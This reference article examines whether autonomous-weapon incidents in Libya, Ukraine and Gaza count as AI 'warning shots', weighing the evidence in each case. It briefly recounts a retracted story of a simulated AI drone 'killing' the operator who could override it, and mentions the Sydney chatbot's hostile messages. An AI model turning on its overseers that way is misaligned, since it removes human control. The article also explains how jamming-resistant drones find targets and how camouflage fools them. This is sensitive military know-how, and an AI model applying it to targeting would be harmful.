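# Military autonomous weapon incidents as possible AI warning shots

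## What would make a battlefield incident a warning shot about AI?

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is a harm or near miss that leads many people to take larger dangers from AI seriously before they arrive. A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but didn't, because of luck or because someone intervened. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the phrase, as AI safety researchers use it, to a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano. The hope is that governments that dismiss arguments about these dangers might respond to an event.

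War is an obvious place to look for an AI warning shot because armed forces already use AI to pick out targets and steer weapons onto them. Journalists and investigators have reported attacks by autonomous drones in Libya and Ukraine and AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran, and automated air defences have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. Whether any of these incidents counts as a warning shot depends partly on what happened and partly on how the term is defined, which people disagree about.

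### Alarm and evidence

AISafety.info records a broad use of "warning shot", for any AI-caused event that inspires concern, and a narrow one, only for disasters such as mass death. AI Impacts' survey of precedents from nuclear power, medicine and other fields, *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), quotes a similarly narrow definition: a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people worry more about future catastrophes. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo looked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI. A commenter replied that this was a high bar, because COVID-19 probably wouldn't meet it as a warning about worse pandemics.

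These definitions depend on what people think afterwards. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead defines a warning shot by the event itself, as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its makers or users did not intend. The term can therefore mean an event that alarms people or an event that gives real evidence of a larger danger, and an event can do either without the other.

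Alarm without evidence is common. In June 2023 the Guardian reported on a US Air Force simulation that never took place. In the story, an AI drone "killed" its operator, who could override its decisions to fire. News outlets around the world picked it up. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) explains that the story was retracted within a day, and that the colonel who had told it said he had meant a thought experiment. Critics of autonomous weapons maintained that the case still showed an urgent need for international law. The colonel said that nobody would have to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. His argument may be right, but the headline added no evidence for it.

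For evidence without alarm, take the cyberattack of 2015 that cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. It showed that hackers could switch off part of a country's grid. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the attacks on Ukraine's grid nevertheless made little lasting impression outside the security community. (No AI agent took part, but the pattern carries over.)

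Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, has objected that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He was writing about Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot persona whose hostile messages to users made news in 2023, and his point was that what one person takes as a warning, another sees as a minor bug that is easily patched. He is right that alarm depends on the audience. His objection is weaker when applied to evidence, though people's view of the risk after an incident still depends a lot on their starting estimate. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, cites a study in which sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after an escalating series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

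It can also be hard to say what a battlefield incident is evidence of. A drone that kills the soldiers its operators sent it to kill shows no misalignment. The incident may show that armies under pressure will hand lethal decisions to software before anyone can check it properly, or that nobody can reconstruct afterwards who decided what. Both problems are also part of the wider risk from AI, but someone who worries mainly about machines with their own aims will learn little from an incident in which the weapon worked as intended.

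### Autonomy and human control

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The full definition, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The wording dates from January 2023 and keeps the 2012 definition but drops the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. It may change again, because the president told the Pentagon in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

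The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a very similar definition. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises it as weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. According to the ICRC, sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system compares the readings with a target profile that people defined in advance. Neither definition binds states, which did not agree on even the basic elements of a common definition until their talks in Geneva in September 2026.

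Neither definition mentions AI. Wood points out that both cover weapons that armed forces have used for decades, such as the Phalanx, a shipboard gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions (drones that can wait over an area and then destroy themselves by striking a target). An autonomous weapon may run on fairly simple rules, and an AI system may play a large part in an attack carried out with an ordinary bomb. Public debate tends to treat autonomous weapons and military AI as the same thing. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bareis and Bächle find that the existing definitions leave plenty of room for different technologies, and that people fill the gaps with imagination, including science fiction.

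Soldiers and diplomats often describe human control of weapons in terms of a loop. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves each attack. A person *on the loop* can only stop an attack that the weapon would otherwise carry out by itself. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody has any part in the attack after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous in American policy.

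The terms are useful but imprecise. Outlook India cautions that they are not universally agreed legal classes, and that the real degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it and whether an operator can intervene before it strikes. An operator with only two seconds to veto a strike has little control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also reduce human approval to a formality. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite such a requirement. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

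### One attack, step by step

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy enemy air-defence vehicles hidden in woodland. Its staff must first *find* a possible target, perhaps from a shape under the trees in a drone's video or a burst of radio traffic. They *identify* it as an enemy launcher rather than a farmer's lorry. They *select* it from all the targets they know of, choosing to attack it now and with a particular weapon. A commander *approves* the attack after weighing whether it is lawful and what it may do to people nearby. The weapon *strikes*. Then somebody *assesses* the result and decides whether to attack again.

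Software can take over at different points in this sequence, which soldiers call the kill chain. A targeting support system proposes, ranks or prepares targets for people who then order the attack. Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, which a person has usually chosen.

| Stage | With a targeting support system | With terminal guidance | With a fully autonomous weapon |
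|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software sifts the sensor data | People | Software, within an area that people set |
| Identify | Software proposes, people check | People | Software |
| Select | Software ranks, people choose | People | Software |
| Approve | People | People | People approve the launch, but not the particular target |
| Strike | Any weapon, with or without AI | Software, on the last stretch | Software |
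| Assess | People, often with software | People | People, if they can see the result |

A decision-support system is used early in the targeting process and doesn't control the weapon. One example is Lavender, which, according to journalists, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for the Israeli military. Terminal guidance takes over late in an attack, typically because jamming has cut the link between drone and pilot. A fully autonomous weapon handles most of the steps from finding a target to striking it, so the human decision comes earlier and in more general terms, such as "hit whatever launchers are in that wood" instead of "hit that launcher".

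A drone that tracks a target its pilot chose may have nearly the same hardware as one that picks its own target, which makes cases such as the Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 contested. People sent that drone to the area, and software reportedly chose what to hit there, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). CSIS proposes treating the whole sequence leading to a strike as a weapon system and rewriting the definition accordingly. On that view, how much people still decided anywhere in the sequence matters more than whether the last machine was autonomous.

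### Five conditions for alarm about AI

For a battlefield incident to cause alarm about AI, five things probably have to happen:

1. The incident becomes known.
2. Somebody establishes AI's part in it.
3. People see it as a failure or a wrong, and not as normal use.
4. The audience feels that it concerns them.
5. Someone turns the concern into a demand.

These five conditions are this reference's own analytical aid, not an established theory. The closest published framework, in the post *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, has eight criteria, including that the event is sudden, that it is unexpected, and that it turns people against further AI development. Those criteria are harder to meet because they are meant to identify events that would lead to effective action against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The five conditions cover only whether an incident would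 cause alarm, and an incident could meet them all without being good evidence of anything.

A battlefield incident may not become publicly known, because states classify most of their work on autonomous weapons, as Bareis and Bächle observe, and the front line has few independent witnesses. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) dates what was probably the first killing by autonomous drones, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, to two years before he wrote. One of the press reports he links to is from June 2026.

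Attribution also matters, which means establishing whether an AI system was involved in a harm and how much it contributed. Under the LessWrong framework, an incident can cause alarm even if AI was not actually responsible, so long as people perceive it as the cause. Using the incident as evidence about AI, however, requires more than that perception. The framework also includes the possibility that people may blame the drone, its manufacturer or the force that used it, and never the companies that develop AI.

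Even undisputed facts about an incident may not alarm people. A drone that kills enemy soldiers has done what its army bought it for, and if such drones are introduced in small steps, each step looks normal by the time the next one comes. Ukraine presents its ground robots as machines that are destroyed in place of soldiers, and its General Staff credits them with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent, which is more likely to make people want robots than fear them. Wood argues that even real failures in testing deserve a calm response, because engineers learn from them and an outcry teaches manufacturers to hide them. That argument is reasonable for test ranges but much weaker once a weapon is in use around civilians.

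Distance matters too, and an attack's technical severity seems to count for less than its disruption of daily life. The cyberattack on Ukraine's grid contrasts with a 2021 attack in the United States, when criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-east, and the operator suspended the flow. The attack did no physical damage, but drivers queued for petrol, prices jumped and the White House stepped in. The LessWrong post calls it arguably the most felt cyber event in American history.

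People also have to turn concern into political pressure. In the model that AI Impacts uses, activists use an event to argue that a technology needs rules, and their pressure leads to policy. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers. The suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory has led to some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research, but no significant change in policy.

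### How to tell whether alarm occurred

Others can check for alarm in press coverage, polls, legislative action, and changes in military practice and company policy. Press coverage is the weakest evidence, because almost any story about a killer robot gets covered for a day or two, including the false one of 2023. It is stronger evidence if it lasts for weeks and reporters return to the case later. Polls are better if pollsters ask the same question before and after the incident. In a cautionary example from AI Impacts, opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. The AI Impacts survey lists mad cow disease among the events behind the policies that followed, although it rates the disease's relevance to genetic modification as low.

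A battlefield incident works as a warning shot about AI only when it makes people worry about what AI systems could do later or elsewhere. People may be appalled by a war without caring about the software used in it. They may also want a ban on one kind of drone, as they might on landmines, without drawing any conclusion about AI in general.

Timing also needs care, because alarm may have causes other than an incident. In June 2026 the US senator Ruben Gallego asked the Defense Secretary how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire on American troops by autonomous or AI-enabled systems, according to the Office of Senator Gallego (2026). The presidential memorandum prompted his question. Earlier that year, in a dispute over contract terms, the AI developer Anthropic rejected changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the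 Pentagon retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

A change in military rules can even weaken safeguards. The memorandum of June 2026 ordered regular revisions of the directive to keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and Gallego's letter (2026) expressed fear that the new text would speed up the deployment of weapons and shorten their testing.

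## Have autonomous drones killed people in Libya and Ukraine?

Autonomous drones have probably killed people in Ukraine, where a Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026 after its operators left the final choice of target to software. Nobody has shown that an autonomous drone killed anyone in Libya, where the first such story came from.

A report that an autonomous drone killed someone involves three claims: the drone was there, its software chose the target, and someone died in the attack. Wreckage can confirm the first claim, and hospital records can confirm the third. The second is much harder to check because piloted and autonomous attacks can look the same from the ground, and the explosion can destroy the onboard computer that would show the difference.

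| Case | Was the weapon there? | Did it choose its own target? | Did it kill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020: Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopters | Yes, on the finding of a UN panel | Possible, but not shown | Not shown |
| Near Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, about mid-2024: ten Ukrainian quadcopters | Plausible, mainly on one man's word | Same | Same |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 6 July 2026: Russian Molniya drone | Yes, on strong evidence | Probably, at a petrol station that people had picked | Yes, three civilians, though it missed its target |

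### How a drone finds a target without a radio link

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers by video that the drone sends back by radio. A jammer blocks that link with noise, and often also blocks the satellite signals the drone navigates by. The link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres before the target, where the drone flies low and close to the enemy's jammers. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) begins with a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, and an enemy drone team that had apparently moved into abandoned warehouses near the Russian border. Before Lipa flew out, another pilot had tried twice to hit the place with standard quadcopters, which are vulnerable to jamming.

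Jamming the pilot's link doesn't stop a drone that can finish the attack by itself. A drone that never needs its pilot can also fly without transmitting, so defenders who listen for radio traffic get no warning. Both sides in Ukraine jam heavily, so both have reason to let drones make the final decisions themselves.

To recognise targets on its own, a drone needs a camera, a small computer and an object-recognition model. Developers train the model on thousands of images of broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. In flight, the model typically processes the video frame by frame. For each object it detects, it outputs a bounding box, a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Models can give high scores to things unlike anything in their training images, so a score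 of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance of being right.

The developers also set a threshold, and the drone ignores anything that scores below it. Suppose a drone searches for ten minutes at 20 frames a second, or 12,000 frames in total. If the model mistakes something harmless for a truck in one frame in 10,000, the drone will still make about one false detection per flight. Developers can raise the threshold, or require an object to stay above it for many frames in a row, but then the drone will also miss more real trucks that are half hidden under trees. Someone has to decide how many wrong targets to risk in order to find more of the right ones, and they decide before launch, perhaps before anyone knows where the drone will fly.

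Once the drone has locked on to an object, steering is fairly simple. Many times a second, the software measures how far the object is from the centre of the picture and turns the drone to centre it. With a camera whose picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a truck 160 pixels to the right of centre is about 16 degrees to the right. On the same camera, a five-metre vehicle half a kilometre away would be only five or six pixels wide, so recognising vehicles at that distance takes a sharper camera or a longer lens. Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones on roughly this problem in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

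To reach the right area, the V2U, a Russian attack drone, compares live images from its camera with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia wanted to depend less on satellite navigation, which Ukrainian jamming has disrupted throughout the war. Because a drone may carry a camera and a computer only to navigate, finding both in a wreck does not by itself show that the drone picks its own targets.

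Most machine vision at the front is still used for terminal guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. Hindustan Times reports that both sides use it routinely. Ukraine's ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use the technology. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published before the 2026 disclosures, still called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration.

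The technical gap between terminal guidance and an autonomous weapon is small, because they differ only in whether a person or software marks the target. In a demonstration that the NZ Herald describes, a drone from the Ukrainian company Vyriy chased a man on a motorcycle until his colleagues switched off the autonomous tracking. Another Ukrainian firm, DevDroid, makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and follow people. They have no automatic firing mode because the company worries about friendly fire. "We can enable it," its head told the BBC in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, but he wants more experience from the front first.

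Recognition software matches appearances, so netting that breaks up a vehicle's outline can hide it, and a good dummy can score higher than a real vehicle covered with branches. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. In a June 2021 Verge article, drone warfare analyst Zachary Kallenborn pointed to a study in which changing a single pixel led machine vision to a radically different conclusion. He worried that a targeting system might mistake a child for a soldier, but said it was an open question how often such errors happen in real use. Rešlová reprints the article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross website.

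Obstacles are another weakness, because a model that can find a propane tank cannot necessarily navigate around the building in front of it.

### Libya: one paragraph in 548 pages

In the spring of 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar, who had been trying to take the city. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya was monitoring the country's arms embargo at the time. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) says in paragraph 63 that remotely controlled combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with further loitering munitions, hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops and attacked them from a distance. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by machine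 vision.

The passage became famous for its next sentence, in which the panel wrote that the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The panel called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

Paragraph 63 describes a capability but leaves out most of the details needed to establish whether an autonomous attack took place. It identifies no victim and gives no date or place for any single strike. Its use of "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or the piloted aircraft hit the retreating troops. The panel also did not say which mode any Kargu-2 was in when it attacked. The panel drew on confidential military sources, UN reporting, two think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary for its whole account of how the war turned, but did not say which of these supported the sentence on programming.

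The evidence that the Kargu-2 was present in Libya is stronger. In its list of embargo violations, the panel recorded identifying the weapon on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible for the transfer. The government announced its offensive in March 2020, but later accounts often give that as the date of the autonomous attack.

The evidence of deaths is also weaker than it first appears. The Verge wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" under attack from these weapons, but in the panel's text the phrase refers to Pantsir air-defence systems that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to his side. People surely died in the retreat. However, Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out at the time that the fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon. McDonald thought it sensible to say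 that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". Kallenborn thought the same passage heavily implied that machine learning had been used in the attack.

The chief executive of STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu, told Nikkei in June 2021 that the drone cannot select a target and attack unless an operator pushes a button. STM had advertised the drone as having "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" and as suitable for use against targets that included people. Both statements may be true, since an operator could press the button and leave the rest to the software. But STM had strong reasons to play up the drone's autonomy in its advertising and to play it down in its denial, so neither statement settles what happened in Libya.

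An outside observer may not have been able to tell whether the drone was operating autonomously. Kallenborn told The Verge, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." In either case, a witness would have seen a quadcopter dive and explode.

The UN published the 548-page report, which was mainly about embargo violations, in March 2021. Few people outside specialist circles noticed paragraph 63 until late May and early June, when many articles reported that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. According to one headline, the age of autonomous killer robots may already be here.

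Many experts were unimpressed, some for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the evidence. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, can circle an area for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar it detects. If the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, then Libya was not the first case. Kallenborn replied that a radar-seeking drone will not mistake a child walking down a street for a target, because the child does not carry a high-powered radar, but a drone that looks for human shapes might.

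The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu considered the argument about a first robot killing misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asked instead whether the drone could comply with the laws of war. Its software would have to distinguish a fighter in civilian clothes from a farmer carrying a rifle to defend his land. It would also have to recognise men who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, which matters when a drone pursues retreating soldiers. Knowingly using a weapon that cannot spare such people may amount, he wrote, to an order to give no quarter, which international law forbids. Nasu nevertheless thought that commanders could use such drones lawfully, for instance by restricting them to areas where they expect no civilians. He was concerned with those precautions rather than with whether a person approved the final strike.

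That August, the ICRC asked states for new binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In its statement, which Rešlová also reprints, the ICRC described existing autonomous weapons as "highly constrained in their use". It said forces used them mostly against certain military objects, in places without civilians and under close human supervision. Quadcopters hunting retreating soldiers do not fit that description. The ICRC seems to have been alarmed much more by where the technology was going than by what had or had not happened in Libya.

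### The test near Chasiv Yar

A far more specific claim emerged on 10 June 2026, when Ukrainian forces were reported to have tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the test took place in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters cut their communications link in what the report called "Terminator mode", then used onboard AI to find and attack targets. No person took part in the final decision. The reported result was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

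The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, whose technology the test used. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that he told New Scientist about the test at a London press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. If he is right, the drones met every part of the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and were used against people, which would make the test a much clearer case than Libya.

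So far, the claim rests mainly on Kokhanovskyy's word, and he sells drones, so he stands to profit if people believe drones can win without pilots. But he described only a single test with a small result, and someone inventing a sales pitch could easily have claimed more. His account also embarrassed his government, which officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The account is believable, but it still needs corroboration, such as a second witness or a recording.

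Mykhailo Fedorov may also have confirmed the core of Kokhanovskyy's story. After losing his post as Ukraine's defence minister, he told The New York Times about more recent Ukrainian tests of a fully autonomous system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions in the same sentence that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as far back as 2024, but the wording leaves it unclear whether Fedorov said that too. The newer tests targeted fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea, and nobody had reported any deaths from them by late August.

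The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the Chasiv Yar test. Small Wars Journal says Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of target interception, but this is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's figures on AI-guided strikes.

If the test happened, it stayed out of public view for two years, and even specialists did not know about it. Kateryna Bondar, the researcher behind the CSIS paper, is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government on defence and innovation. In an interview with Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she tried to dispel myths about the front and said that "killer robots" were not deployed there, at least not yet. Her statement may still have been accurate, because a single test would not amount to deployment.

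The technology press covered the disclosure, and specialists debated it. Gerald Mako wrote in Small Wars Journal that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat, though headlines about Libya had made the same claim five years earlier. He thought the report mattered because governments may start adapting to the possibility of such weapons before anyone confirms the facts. He wanted the Pentagon to specify when a human can be taken out of the loop, and Washington to promote international standards for testing and accountability. He did not propose a ban, which he thought adversaries might ignore.

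### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, also died of their injuries.

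For seven weeks the attack of 6 July was seen as one strike among many. Ukraine's state news agency first counted two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India. *Now Russia and Ukraine are fighting it out on the gas station* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) cites Ukrainian officials as saying that Russian forces hit more than two hundred Ukrainian fuel stations in June and July. Zaporizhzhia alone had 54 such strikes in the 24 days to 27 July, which killed four people and injured 29. If those figures are right, the attack of 6 July accounts for most of the deaths. The city's acting mayor called the campaign "deliberate terrorism". In July the campaign caused a great deal of alarm about Russia and the war.

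On 24 August The New York Times reported that the drone had chosen its final target without a pilot. The paper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of that drone and others that struck the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have reached them, and none of the six was transmitting. They contained Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers made by the American chip company Nvidia. The data on the modules was not encrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images the drone used to navigate, and code that, by their account, showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

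Without an antenna, nobody could have flown the drone by hand, and the radio silence is further evidence that nobody did. Neither fact shows that the drone chose its own target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The terrain images show only how it navigated. The case for target selection depends on the code, and so far the public has only statements from Ukrainian officials and experts about what the code contains. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but this does not establish what software was running on them. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the remains of the one that killed the three civilians. Reuters could not verify the reports independently, according to IRTAFAX's *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю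 після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні*.

The finding fits what is known about Russian development, though Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound monstrous. Tom's Hardware reports that the V2U has been in combat since February 2025, and that Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart that June and found a Jetson Orin inside. After months of self-targeting trials with the V2U, Russia is understood to have begun AI-guided test flights in May 2026 with the Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone of the type that hit Zaporizhzhia. Before the attack of 6 July, Ukraine had also recovered similar wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. The claim is also inconvenient for Ukraine, because its own former defence minister has described tests of the same sort of weapon.

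People still chose the petrol station, the time of launch and, through the software's training, the types of object to attack. According to the investigators, the software picked the particular object to hit, most likely a propane tank, as the drone came in.

Whether the software chose the target therefore depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, the operators chose it, and the software only picked the point to aim at. According to Hindustan Times, however, nobody had marked a target for the drone, which had to reach the area and then look for a kind of object it had been trained to recognise. This second view fits the ICRC's understanding of an autonomous weapon better, because the user does not choose or even know the specific object or the exact moment of the strike. Still, this drone chose among objects on a petrol forecourt, while the ones near Chasiv Yar reportedly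 had to search for their targets. Vadym Kushnikov, a specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Russian system as a tool that people had programmed in advance and trained to recognise certain objects.

The deaths had less to do with target selection than most headlines suggested. The drone failed to clear the apartment building on its approach and never reached the propane tanks, so the point of impact doesn't show what it had selected, or whether it had locked on to anything. Nobody has claimed that the software picked out the three people who died. A human pilot might have hit the same building, and a successful strike on the tanks might have killed more people. But if the investigators are right, an army sent software with an unproven ability to avoid obstacles into a city and let it choose what to blow up there. "Machines are making decisions to strike," said Colonel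 Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences. He also said that the Russians were in effect testing the technology in real combat.

Bondar told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. The claim doesn't rule out earlier undocumented cases, the killing of soldiers, or killings by Ukrainian drones. It still carries some weight because Bondar had spent years telling people that killer robots had not arrived.

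### Reactions since August 2026

News of the investigation spread quickly, but the coverage dropped its qualifications. On the day the investigation appeared, the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, stated the contested point as fact. Reports also differed on the number of deaths, which the Guardian put at one, according to Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit*. The story was still getting attention in late October, two months after the disclosure, when Hindustan Times centred a long article about the coming treaty talks on it.

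Officials were more cautious at first. On 25 August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", referring to machines that target humans autonomously. The warning probably wasn't a response to the previous day's article, because Guterres had already called for a legal ban on 7 July, before the public knew anything about the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone. When reporters asked about the drone at a press conference on 25 August, senior UN and ICRC officials declined to comment.

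In their joint warning, Guterres and Spoljaric drew the line at machines autonomously targeting humans. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, but it was apparently looking for propane tanks, so it did not cross that line. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the test near Chasiv Yar did cross it, and the people it killed were enemy soldiers.

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the UN Human Rights Council that he was "horrified" by reports that autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians, and he joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. He also mentioned reports of Ukrainian field tests, according to AFP's *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*. He dated the Russian strike to August, but that was when the article appeared, not when the attack happened. His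 statement is the clearest official reaction to any of the three cases, and it concerned a kind of weapon rather than AI in general. At the press conference in August, Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the UN disarmament office in Geneva, had told reporters that AI and autonomous weapons were "somewhat different" matters, since AI can be built into such a weapon but is not one in itself.

Two days before Türk spoke, 128 countries had agreed in Geneva on a text that sets out what autonomous weapons are. The drone should not be credited with that agreement, because governments had been discussing the subject there for 12 years. Campaigners accused the United States and Russia in particular of trying to weaken the text. The countries postponed the harder decision of whether to negotiate a treaty until a conference in November 2026, where it would need consensus. Lex International, a philanthropic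 fund in Geneva, counts the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

In Zaporizhzhia the response was physical. The city's defences now include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, along with the sheeting around the tanks.

The disclosure also involved Nvidia, a large AI company, though only as a supplier of parts. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the Jetson Orin module to students, developers and startups, does not offer it in Russia and did not design it for military use. It also said that it cannot track the modules after a sale and that many resellers carry used ones. Ukrainian investigators have found the module in four families of Russian weapon, including the S-71M cruise missile. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* points out that the one in the missile dated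 from March 2025, well after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. American export controls cover the powerful AI chips used in data centres, but not the Jetson Orin, which starts at $249.

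## What did AI do in the targeting of Gaza?

In Gaza, unlike in Zaporizhzhia, software only proposed people and buildings to attack, and Israeli officers ordered the strikes. Human Rights Watch (2024) therefore doesn't count any of the Israeli tools as an autonomous weapon.

People disagree about how much the officers really decided. Several officers say they approved targets within seconds early in the war. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reply that their rules require an analyst to examine every target independently.

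The accusation became public in April 2024, when +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. Two American newspapers published investigations in December. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on New York Times interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, drew on accounts from more than a dozen people who knew the systems.

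### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes places to bomb. It searches intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and produces coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military sites. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer then enters it in the target bank, the army's store of targets for future strikes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase, if both figures refer to the same kind of target.

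The Israeli military advertised the Gospel, announcing in November 2023 that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in all, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch thinks that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the software data on people the army already suspects and on a large population about whom the army knows nothing definite. The software finds features that the suspects share and looks for them in everyone else. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can changing phones or addresses often.

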